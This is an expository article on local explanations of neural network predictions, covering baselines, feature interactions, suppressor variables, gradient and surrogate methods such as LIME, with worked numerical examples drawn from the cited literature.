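# Local explanations of neural networks and why nonlinearity makes them hard to extract

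## What it means to explain one prediction

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a bank's software turned down one applicant or why an image classifier labeled one photograph a wolf. Most local explanations give each part of the input a score for how much it mattered. Doctors, lenders and engineers want these explanations so they can check a prediction before acting on it. Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people who deploy a high-risk system be able to interpret its output.

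Anyone can read such scores directly from the simplest models. This is harder with neural networks because the effect of one part of the input depends on the other parts. Many different lists of scores can therefore fit the same prediction, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for choosing among them.

### One prediction and the whole model

A trained model is a fixed function. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as f: ℝᵈ → ℝ, which means that it takes a list of d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns a single number, the score. Each xi is a feature, one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word (coded as a number) or a column of a table. The score measures the evidence for some answer. Software turns it into a decision by checking whether it passes a threshold or, with several possible answers, whether it is higher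 than the scores for the others.

A global explanation describes how f behaves in general, and a local explanation says why f took the value it did at one x. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts which critical care patients will die. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient.

Even on small problems, an explanation of a classifier's average behavior can differ from an explanation of one prediction. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a classifier that uses four measurements to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size mattered most, but the classifier rejected *Iris setosa* flowers because their petals were too small and *Iris virginica* flowers because theirs were too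 large. These opposite effects would partly cancel in an average over all the flowers, so a reader would learn little from it about any single flower.

Local explanations also don't easily give a picture of the whole model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, note that reading many of them takes a lot of effort and that it is unclear whether anyone can combine them without contradiction. They instead describe the whole network with one curve per feature, showing how the prediction changes across that feature's range, and offer this as a complement to local explanations. These curves are usually less accurate than local explanations about any one case.

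### The linear model

Much of the thinking about local explanations starts from a model that hardly needs them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ0 + Σ θi xi

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons for calling this model interpretable. Its features correspond to observations, such as measurements. The sign and size of each coefficient's contribution show whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down and by how much. The contributions are added together, so a reader can consider one feature without knowing the values of the others.

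Suppose a lender scores applicants on annual income (x1) and existing debt (x2), both in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores 25 or more. The model is

f(x) = 20 + 0.5·x1 − 1·x2

An applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 30 scores 20 + 30 − 30 = 20, and the lender refuses the loan. The sum shows how the score came about, with income adding 30 points and debt taking 30 away. Paying off 5 thousand of debt would raise the score to 25, enough for the loan. The same repayment would add 5 points at any income, since each thousand of debt lowers the score by one point.

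Even so, there is more than one way to state the contributions. The raw terms make income and debt look equally important. But the applicant probably wants to know why other people get loans and she does not, so it is better to compare her with an average applicant. If average income is 50 and average debt is 15, the average score is 30.

| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution measured from zero | Contribution measured from the average |
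|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | +30 | +5 |
| Debt | −1 | 30 | 15 | −30 | −15 |
| Sum | | | | 0 | −10 |

Measured from the average, debt is the whole problem and income helps a little. Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines. A baseline is the reference input (or distribution of inputs) that represents a feature's absence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution needs a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image recognition, they suggest a black image. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the formula used in the last column for linear models with independent features, which multiplies the coefficient by the feature's difference from its average.

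The contributions in each column sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which is 20 − 20 = 0 in one column and 20 − 30 = −10 in the other. This property is called completeness, and a linear model has it automatically for any baseline.

Even linear models can be hard to interpret. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that nobody can hold a linear model with many features in mind, and that coefficients can be fragile. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The coefficient still describes its own model exactly, but it is a poor guide to vaccination's effect on flu risk.

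### What a neural network adds

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies a linear transformation, like the lender's formula but with many outputs, and then passes each output through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear step, the whole chain would be equivalent to a single linear model, no matter how many layers it had.

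Suppose the lender's new model contains a unit that computes max(0, x2 − 0.4·x1), a penalty for debt that is high relative to income. For the applicant above, it gives 30 − 24 = 6, and another thousand of debt would raise it to 7. For someone with the same debt and an income of 100, it gives max(0, −10) = 0, and another thousand of debt would leave it at 0.

This small unit is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of the subject.

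The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the lender's linear model, the gradient is the model's coefficients, (0.5, −1), for every applicant. For the ReLU unit, it is (−0.4, 1) for the first applicant and (0, 0) for the second. A network's gradient is the closest thing it has to a set of coefficients, but it can vary with the input.

An interaction is the part of a model's output that depends on several features jointly and cannot be split into single-feature terms. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) formally defines several features as interacting if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of them. With two features, this means that f(x1, x2) is not g(x1) + h(x2) for any g and h. A function that does split this way is additive. The linear model is additive, but the ReLU unit is not, because the effect of an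 extra thousand of debt on its output depends on income. This dependence is why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's third property fails for networks.

An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, offered as a local explanation. The contributions in the table are attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey of the methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that "attribution" is narrower than "explanation", because one can also explain a prediction with similar examples, with rules, or with changes that would have altered the outcome. The baseline for an attribution is a choice, and they list several in common use, including all zeros, the population average, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

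The last term, neighborhood, means the set or distribution of nearby inputs over which an explanation is meant to hold. Explaining a linear model doesn't require one, because its coefficients are the same everywhere, but explaining a network does. The neighborhood might include applicants whose income and debt are within a thousand dollars of the original applicant's, or, for a model that reads text, every version of a sentence with some of its words deleted. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose the neighborhood, because the network doesn't come with one.

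### Faithful, plausible, and true of the world

People ask at least three things of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A program trained to imitate human-written explanations may produce very plausible text, but nothing ensures that any of it is faithful. As an example of the harm, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the model's reasons.

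They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

A well-known experiment shows the opposite case, in which an explanation is useful because it is faithful. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its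 predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations highlighting the parts of each image that led to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The result is persuasive largely because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the flaw and knew what a faithful explanation should reveal. Users of ordinary models don't know this in advance. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still judge faithfulness through indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

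The remaining demand is that an explanation be true of the world. A faithful explanation describes the associations a model has learned, whether or not they reflect causes. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton observes that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. An explanation that attributes a low score to the debt ratio may be faithful to the model, and acting on it in this way may well raise the score without making the person any more able to repay.

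A less obvious problem arises when a model uses one feature to remove noise from another. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example, which we can picture as two microphones. The first records speech plus a hum, x1 = s + d, and the second records only the hum, x2 = d. The model recovers the speech by subtraction, s = x1 − x2, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. The second microphone seems as important as the first because its coefficient is equally large in magnitude, even though it records no speech.

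Haufe and colleagues show that many popular methods give weight to features of this kind, which statisticians call suppressors, and they conclude that such methods cannot reliably support scientific discovery or show where to intervene. That seems right, but the problem is in what readers infer from the weights. The coefficient of −1 describes the model accurately, because the hum comes back if the second recording is removed. Whether that is enough depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that a refused loan applicant needs an account of the bank's particular model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the biology and hardly at all about the model.

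### From gradients to five views

When Baehrens and colleagues wrote in 2009, most methods ranked features for a whole dataset, and decision trees were the only classifiers they knew of that came with explanations of individual cases. They proposed explaining a prediction with the gradient of the predicted probability at that input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the same idea to image networks and displayed the result as a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, the method behind the husky experiment, which fits a small linear model around one prediction. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which they based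 on a game-theory rule for dividing winnings. By 2026 Sarpong and Commey could draw on 56 papers that each introduced a method.

Researchers now hold five main views of what a local explanation should be. Some want a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network on inputs near the one in question. Others want to divide the output among the features in shares that add up to the whole. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would build the explanation into the network, which then computes its output from coefficients that a person can inspect. Some researchers take a stricter view and require a guarantee, such as a set of features whose values fix the output regardless of the other features. Those who study the insides of networks want an explanation to follow the internal computation, because scores on the input don't show how the network computed its answer.

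## How nonlinearity mixes the contributions of features

One ReLU unit with two features is enough to make contributions ambiguous. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and the unit computes

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is 1 when both features are 1, and 0 for the other three inputs. A lender's network might contain such a unit, with x1 = 1 for applicants who have a steady job and x2 = 1 for applicants who have savings. For an applicant with both, the unit outputs 1, and the lender wants to know how much of that output to attribute to the job and how much to the savings.

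We could give neither the job nor the savings any credit, (0, 0), because either one alone gives an output of 0. We could also give each a credit of 1, (1, 1), because removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Anyone who wants the credit to add up to the output will prefer to split it equally, (½, ½).

### Main, total and distributed effects

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) name these ways of assigning credit in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. The paper is a later version of the study mentioned above that describes a network with one curve per feature.

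A main effect leaves out every interaction involving the feature, which gives (0, 0) here. A total effect gives the feature full credit for each one, so job and savings both get credit for the same point and the scores are (1, 1). A distributed effect splits the interaction between the features by some rule, and an equal split gives (½, ½). Tan and colleagues don't think main or total effects are the right way to allocate an interaction. Main effects undercount a feature's influence and total effects overcount it, but both are useful reference points for the methods in between.

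The ambiguity comes from the unit's fixed term, −1. At the input (1, 1) the sum is positive, so the unit computes x1 + x2 − 1. Its gradient there is (1, 1), the same as the total effects, which gives the features two points of credit, but the fixed term reduces the output to 1. In the lender's linear model, the fixed term was the same for everyone and dropped out of any comparison with the baseline. Here it doesn't drop out, because at the baseline (0, 0) the ReLU outputs 0 rather than −1. One point therefore has to be deducted from the features' credit. Splitting the deduction equally gives (½, ½), and taking it all from savings gives (1, 0).

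The gap between the main effects and the total effects widens as more features interact. A unit that computes max(0, x1 + … + x10 − 9) outputs 1 only when all ten features are 1. At that input, the main effects sum to 0 and the total effects sum to 10, while the output is 1.

### Two exact readings of one output

The same thing happens without a ReLU whenever a model multiplies features together. Suppose a worker earns 1 an hour plus an hourly bonus. If x1 is the number of hours and x2 is the bonus, the pay is

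f(x1, x2) = x1 + x1·x2

Someone who works 2 hours with a bonus of 3 earns 2 + 6 = 8. We can write this pay in the form of a linear model, as a coefficient times hours plus a coefficient times bonus, if we let the coefficients depend on the input x. The pay is then f(x) = θ(x)·x, where θ(x) is the list of coefficients at x.

There are at least two natural ways to choose the coefficients. If we take the hourly rate, 1 + x2, as the coefficient of hours, the coefficients at this input are (4, 0) and the contributions are (8, 0), so hours explain all of the pay. If we take 1 as the coefficient of hours and x1 as the coefficient of the bonus, the coefficients are (1, 2) and the contributions are (2, 6), so the bonus explains most of the pay. Both formulas are exact at every input.

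| Way of giving credit at (2, 3) | Hours | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total effects | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Coefficients (4, 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Coefficients (1, 2) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Equal split of the interaction | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Each row is a reasonable measure of what the features contribute. A feature's main effect is what it adds when the other feature is zero. Its total effect is what the worker would lose if that feature dropped to zero. The contributions (2, 6) come from starting at zero and adding the hours before the bonus, and (8, 0) from adding the bonus first, when it pays nothing because there are no hours. Averaging over the two orders gives (5, 3). Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, extend this average to any number of features.

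Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that a linear model adds up its terms "without conflating" the separate effects of the features. In the lender's linear model, the term 0.5·x1 depends only on income. In the worker's pay, the product x1·x2 depends on both hours and the bonus. The coefficient of hours is therefore 1 + x2, which equals 4 only when the bonus is 3. A reader who took 4 as fixed would expect two more hours to add 8 to any worker's pay, but they would add only 2 for a worker with no bonus.

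So coefficients that depend on the input explain nothing on their own. We can write any function as a sum of features multiplied by such coefficients. Wherever x1 is not zero, we can set its coefficient to f(x)/x1 and the others to zero, and the terms will sum to the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that their own model form, θ(x)·x, is surely no more interpretable than any deep network without further constraints, and they require the coefficients to change slowly from one input to the next.

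The problem can appear even when the relationship in the data is linear. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of y = x1 + 3·x2 at the input (2, 4), where the output is 14. A network that computes new coefficients for each input can report 7 and 0 instead of the correct 1 and 3, because 7·2 + 0·4 is also 14. Training that rewards only correct predictions does not favor either pair.

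Hammer and colleagues then trained such a model, called an interpretable mesomorphic network, on artificial data with two features. One part of the model produces an intercept and a coefficient for each feature, and the prediction is the intercept plus the sum of the features weighted by their coefficients. At an arbitrarily chosen data point, the true effects were 0.67 and 0.90, but the model's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009. Almost the whole prediction came from the intercept, so a reader would conclude that neither feature mattered. Yet the model's mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, not much worse than the true function's 0.0100. This one data point shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful coefficients.

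The original design included a penalty on large coefficients, to encourage explanations that use few features. According to Hammer and colleagues, this penalty made the problem worse. In the earlier example, the correct coefficients, 1 and 3, have a total size of 4. The coefficients 0 and 3.5 also give 14 but have a total size of only 3.5, so the penalty favors them over the correct ones.

### The reference point changes the main effects

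The main effects may look like the one solid part of all this, with disagreement only over who gets the interaction. In fact the line between a main effect and an interaction also moves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for any model with a product term. For any numbers α and β,

a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2 = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)·x1 + (c + dα)·x2 + d·(x1 − α)(x2 − β)

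The two sides always make the same predictions, but the coefficients on x1 and x2 differ. For the worker's pay, take α = β = 1, which amounts to measuring the interaction from 1 hour and a bonus of 1 instead of from zero. The formula becomes

f = −1 + 2·x1 + x2 + (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1)

The bonus now has a main effect that it didn't have before, although the worker and the pay are unchanged. We can also make the main effects vanish by writing the same pay as x1·(x2 + 1), a pure product.

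Lengerich and colleagues demonstrate the same thing for logical functions. Once we move everything we can into main effects, AND and OR, which look like different kinds of interaction, leave the same pattern apart from its sign. That pattern is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which depends only on whether the two features agree. A model that has an AND in its interaction table can therefore be identical to one that has an OR, with the main effects making up the difference.

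They propose that an interaction should contain only what no smaller set of features can account for, on average over the data. Their procedure subtracts the average of each row or column of an interaction table from its entries, adds that average to the corresponding main effect, and repeats until every average is zero. This leaves the predictions unchanged. Unless the data are degenerate, the result is unique, and statisticians call it the functional ANOVA decomposition.

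But the rule averages over a distribution of data, and the answer depends on which distribution is used. In the earlier example, a unit outputs 1 for an applicant with both a job and savings. If half of all applicants have a job and half have savings, independently of each other, the average output is 0.25. Our applicant is 0.75 above that average, and the decomposition assigns 0.25 to the job, 0.25 to the savings and 0.25 to the interaction. If 90% of applicants have a job instead, the average output is 0.45, and the decomposition assigns 0.05 to the job, 0.45 to the savings and 0.05 to the interaction. Savings now get most of the credit because fewer applicants have savings than have a job.

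That reasonably explains why this applicant did better than most, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the unit computes, since the unit is the same in both cases. The choice can matter a lot on real data. Tan and colleagues mention that the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed significantly when Lengerich and colleagues moved the main effects out of the interactions in a model of hospital records.

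### What one curve per feature leaves out

Tan and colleagues ask how much of this trouble shows up in trained networks. They start from the principle that no unique additive explanation can perfectly describe a model that is not additive. They add that even an additive model may not have a unique explanation if its features are correlated. For instance, if two features were equal in every row of the data, x1 + x2 and 2·x1 would fit equally well. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, review several such ambiguities and urge caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

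The study compares four ways of drawing one curve per feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to a chosen value in every row of the data and averages the network's predictions, then repeats this for other values. Distillation trains an additive model to reproduce the network's outputs. The other two methods average local attributions over the data, one using Shapley values and the other using the gradient times the input. All four produce global explanations, so we should be careful when applying the results to single predictions.

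The first experiments used artificial functions with known formulas. One of them, F1, is a sum of single-feature terms with no interactions. The term 3·x1 is a straight line, and others, such as x2³ and exp(−2·x4²), are curved. Tan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, and trained two networks to predict F1. The larger network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, had a root mean squared error of 0.14, and the smaller, with a single layer of 8 units, had an error of 0.46. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02, so additive curves could represent the function. Yet the curves distilled from the networks differed from the formula, and those from the smaller network differed more. Tan and colleagues conclude that the curves describe the networks, including their mistakes, and not the data.

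That is good evidence that the explanations follow the model, but it doesn't prove an exact match. The curves distilled from the larger network had an error of 0.12, slightly lower than the network's own 0.14, so they must have left out some of what it does.

A second function, F2, adds three interactions to F1: x1·x2, |x3| raised to the power 2|x4|, and the secant of x3·x5·x6. The main effect of x4 is exp(−2·x4²). Its total effect also includes its interaction with x3, averaged over all values of x3, which equals 1/(2|x4| + 1). At x4 = 0, the main effect is 1 and the total effect is 2. The curves that Tan and colleagues extracted from a network trained on F2 included much of this extra term, but each method allocated the interactions slightly differently. The researchers regard all the allocations as valid and see no way to measure which is better.

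The product x1·x2 doesn't appear in any of the global curves because, for a given x1, positive and negative values of x2 cancel and the interaction averages to zero. It doesn't cancel in a single prediction. At x1 = 1, the term 3·x1 always contributes 3, but the product adds anything from −1 to 1 depending on x2, and a local explanation has to assign that amount to something.

Another experiment tested correlated features on Bikeshare, a dataset of bike rentals. The task is to predict the number of rentals from 12 features, including the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. The researchers doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, retrained the network and distilled new curves. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature, though they had hoped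 to see it only in the first. They made a similar edit for humidity, which correlates only weakly with the other features, and report no such effect on the other features' curves.

Tan and colleagues conclude from this that additive explanations spread effects across correlated features, so that nobody can analyze such features one at a time. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanation or the network spread the effect. The two temperatures are almost interchangeable in the data, so the retrained network may well have used both, in which case the second bump is faithful to the network. Either way, an attribution for one cold morning is hard to interpret, because it may assign the weather's effect to either feature or split it between them.

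The researchers then used each type of explanation on its own to predict the original labels on five data sets, and measured its accuracy. The first two columns show errors, where lower is better. The other columns show AUC, the chance in percent that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one, where higher is better.

| | Bikeshare (error) | Loan risk (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO credit (AUC) |
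|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Distilled curves | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Distilled curves plus pairs of features | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |
| Distilled decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
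| Averaged gradient times input | 1.25 | 6.04 | 80.95 | 81.88 | 79.28 |

On Bikeshare, adding pairs of features to the explanation cut the error from 0.98 to 0.60. This is probably because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, when commuters ride at rush hour. On the pneumonia and credit data, single-feature curves did as well as the network, and adding pairs made almost no difference. How much an additive explanation leaves out therefore depends on the problem.

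These figures don't carry over to local explanations. When Tan and colleagues used each point's own Shapley values instead of averages, the error on Bikeshare fell from 1.02 to 0.37, about the same as the network's. They conclude that the method excels at local explanation, but Shapley values sum to the network's output by design, so they were bound to predict about as well as the network. The contributions (8, 0) and (2, 6) would pass the same test, since both reproduce the worker's pay exactly. An interaction causes measurable error in a global curve, but in a local attribution it becomes part of the scores, which then add up without error but change whenever another feature changes.

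### Whether people can use additive explanations

Decision trees can include interactions that additive explanations leave out. Tan and colleagues tested whether this makes trees better for explaining a network to people. Their 50 participants had studied machine learning or were doctoral students in technical subjects. Each participant saw one type of explanation of the Bikeshare network and answered questions about it.

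In the main comparison, 24 people saw either five distilled curves or a tree four levels deep that used the same five features. Among curve readers, 75% correctly ranked the two most important features and 45% correctly ranked all five, compared with 58% and 0% of tree readers. The curves showed peaks in the morning and late afternoon, which 42% of curve readers and no tree readers described as commuting or rush hour. The data also wrongly showed lower demand in spring than in winter, and 33% of curve readers and 8% of tree readers caught this error. People took about 12 minutes with the curves and about 17 with the tree.

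Each group had only around a dozen people, so 33% against 8% means about four people against one. The tree was also at a disadvantage. The version that fitted on a page was less accurate than the best tree (an error of 1.16 against 0.60), and even a six-level tree, with 64 leaves, was too large to read comfortably.

Simpler explanations were easier to use. When participants had to work out how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20, everyone who saw a small two-feature tree got it right, as did 83% of those who saw a two-feature linear formula, but only 14% of those who saw two curves. The linear formula, however, was the least accurate explanation of the network in the study. Everyone who saw it read it correctly and described demand as simply rising with the hour, so they all missed the rush hours.

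The study supports additive explanations as a way to present a model's overall behavior. Its participants never saw a list of scores for a single prediction, so it doesn't show whether people can use one. A curve shows a feature's effect across its range, which a single score can't do.

### Linear models that give weight to noise

Even in a linear model, where each term belongs to one feature, most of what an explanation shows can be noise that cancels out. In the example of the two microphones, the best model, x1 − x2, gave weight to the second recording, which contained only noise. If the signal y is 1 and the noise is 5, the features are 6 and 5, and their contributions are +6, of which 5 is noise, and −5, which is all noise.

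*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that the noise largely determines the direction of the coefficients. If the noise in x2 were doubled, the best coefficients would be 1 and −½. If the signal in x1 were doubled instead, they would be ½ and −½, half the original pair. In both cases the coefficients show how to extract y from the features, but not which features vary with y.

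Kindermans and colleagues also checked whether this matters in a real network, the image classifier VGG16. They compared the weights of individual neurons with directions estimated from how each neuron's inputs and output vary together. The estimated directions captured more of the information about the output, which suggests that much of what the weights do is filter out distractions.

Variables like x2 are the suppressors mentioned earlier, and they are common outside engineering. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct for this rise, and an explanation will then give weight to age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a medical marker whose normal level differs between men and women.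 The model subtracts the normal level for each sex, and a clinician who sees that sex influences the output may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

The same reasoning applies to audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a large score for a protected attribute, such as sex or race, may mean either that the model uses the attribute to predict the outcome or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. The score alone doesn't show which. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that the score alone also doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that influences both the features and the outcome.

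Haufe and colleagues turn this into a formal test, the statistical association property. A method has the property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when that feature is statistically associated with what the model is supposed to predict. They list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and explanations based on changes that would alter the outcome among the methods that fail. Removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so suppressors will also appear important in tests that remove features and measure the drop in performance.

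Linear models have a known correction, the activation pattern. It replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, the output x1 − x2 equals y, which covaries with x1 but not with x2, so their scores become 1 and 0.

### Suppressors in nonlinear models

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models with curved terms can mislead readers in the same way as linear models, because a feature's curve can be non-flat even when the feature isn't associated with the outcome. Their method, PatternGAM, extends the correction by adapting the activation pattern to such curves. In a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths, Clark and colleagues found that the model used one feature that was uninformative about mortality and used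 another, somewhat informative feature in the opposite direction.

When features interact, the credit that goes to a suppressor varies from one input to the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives an example with two hidden signals, s1 and s2, and noise d. The model sees x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and has to predict whether s1·s2 is positive or negative. The best classifier takes the sign of

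(x1 − x3)(x2 + x3)

which removes the noise from both signals before multiplying them. The gradient of this expression works out to (s2, s1, s1 − s2). If both signals are 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the noise feature gets no weight. If s1 = 1 and s2 = −2, the gradient is (−2, 1, 3), and the largest weight of all goes to x3, which contains nothing but noise. In simulations, LIME and SHAP also gave it substantial importance.

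The paper's remedy, PatternLocal, starts with a surrogate model fitted around the input. It then uses real data near the input to score each feature by how closely it varies with the surrogate's output. In the example, this reduced the average score of x3 almost to zero. The authors also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which small block shapes determine the class, so they knew which pixels were informative. It beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes could move and rotate. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better.

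PatternLocal needs representative training data near the input, and it works best when the data are aligned across examples, as in brain scans but not holiday photographs. It also changes what a score means. A score of zero for x3 is right for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are informative about the outcome. But changing x3 while holding x1 and x2 fixed usually changes the expression that the classifier computes and can reverse its decision, so the same score would mislead an engineer who needs to know what happens when the sensor that measures x3 fails.

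## The view that an explanation is a simple model fitted nearby

A smooth curve looks almost straight up close. This is the basis for the first of the five views, in which a surrogate model explains a prediction. The surrogate is usually linear, so it is as easy to read as the lender's formula, but it is accurate only near one input.

The worker's pay, f = x1 + x1·x2, shows how well this can work. If the hours change from 2 by a and the bonus changes from 3 by b, the pay becomes

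f(2 + a, 3 + b) = 8 + 4a + 2b + ab

A linear surrogate can reproduce every term except the last, ab, which shrinks faster than the changes a and b. If both features rise by 0.1, the pay rises by 0.61 and the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.60.

The best argument for this view is that anyone who can run the model can measure the surrogate's error by drawing new inputs near the original and comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's. Attributions that only have to add up to the output can't be checked this way. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it essential that an explanation match the model's behavior near the input.

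### Gradients and linear regions

As the neighborhood shrinks to a point, the surrogate's coefficients become the gradient, which for this worker is (4, 2). Another hour is worth 4, and another unit of bonus is worth 2.

These slopes don't divide the pay of 8 between the two inputs. The full surrogate is −6 + 4·x1 + 2·x2, and its terms at this input are −6, 8 and 6. The 8 and the 6 are the total effects from the earlier table, and the −6 corrects for counting the interaction twice.

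For a network built from ReLUs, a linear explanation can be exact. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the network computes a single linear function. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that each pattern of which units pass their input on and which output zero holds throughout a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. The paper's method, OpenBox, finds the pattern for a given input and multiplies the layers together to get the linear function's coefficients, so all inputs in the same region receive the same explanation. The lender's unit max(0, x2 − 0.4·x1) has two regions, one for applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income and one for everyone else.

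OpenBox needs the network's weights, and its coefficients are exact only inside the region. A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) switch patterns, although many may never occur. If a region is very small, its coefficients may be correct for a repayment of one cent but wrong for a repayment of $5,000.

Gradients are also noisy in practice. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, write that gradients often highlight random features and ignore important ones. They consider a convincing reason to be that the derivative can fluctuate sharply over small distances, which makes its value at one point less meaningful than its average over nearby points. This is a reason to fit the surrogate over a wider neighborhood.

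### How LIME fits a surrogate

LIME needs only the model's outputs. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues use a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism.

LIME first describes the post in terms a person can understand, whatever the classifier uses internally. For text, these interpretable features are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which words or patches are present, and the original input is all ones.

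It then creates altered copies of the post by deleting words at random (or, for an image, by graying out patches) and runs the classifier on each copy z to get f(z). Copies closer to the original count for more. Each has the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighborhood.

Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

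The sum is the weighted squared error over the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to rule out any surrogate that uses more than K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression method that drives most coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the chosen words by ordinary least squares, and these coefficients are the explanation.

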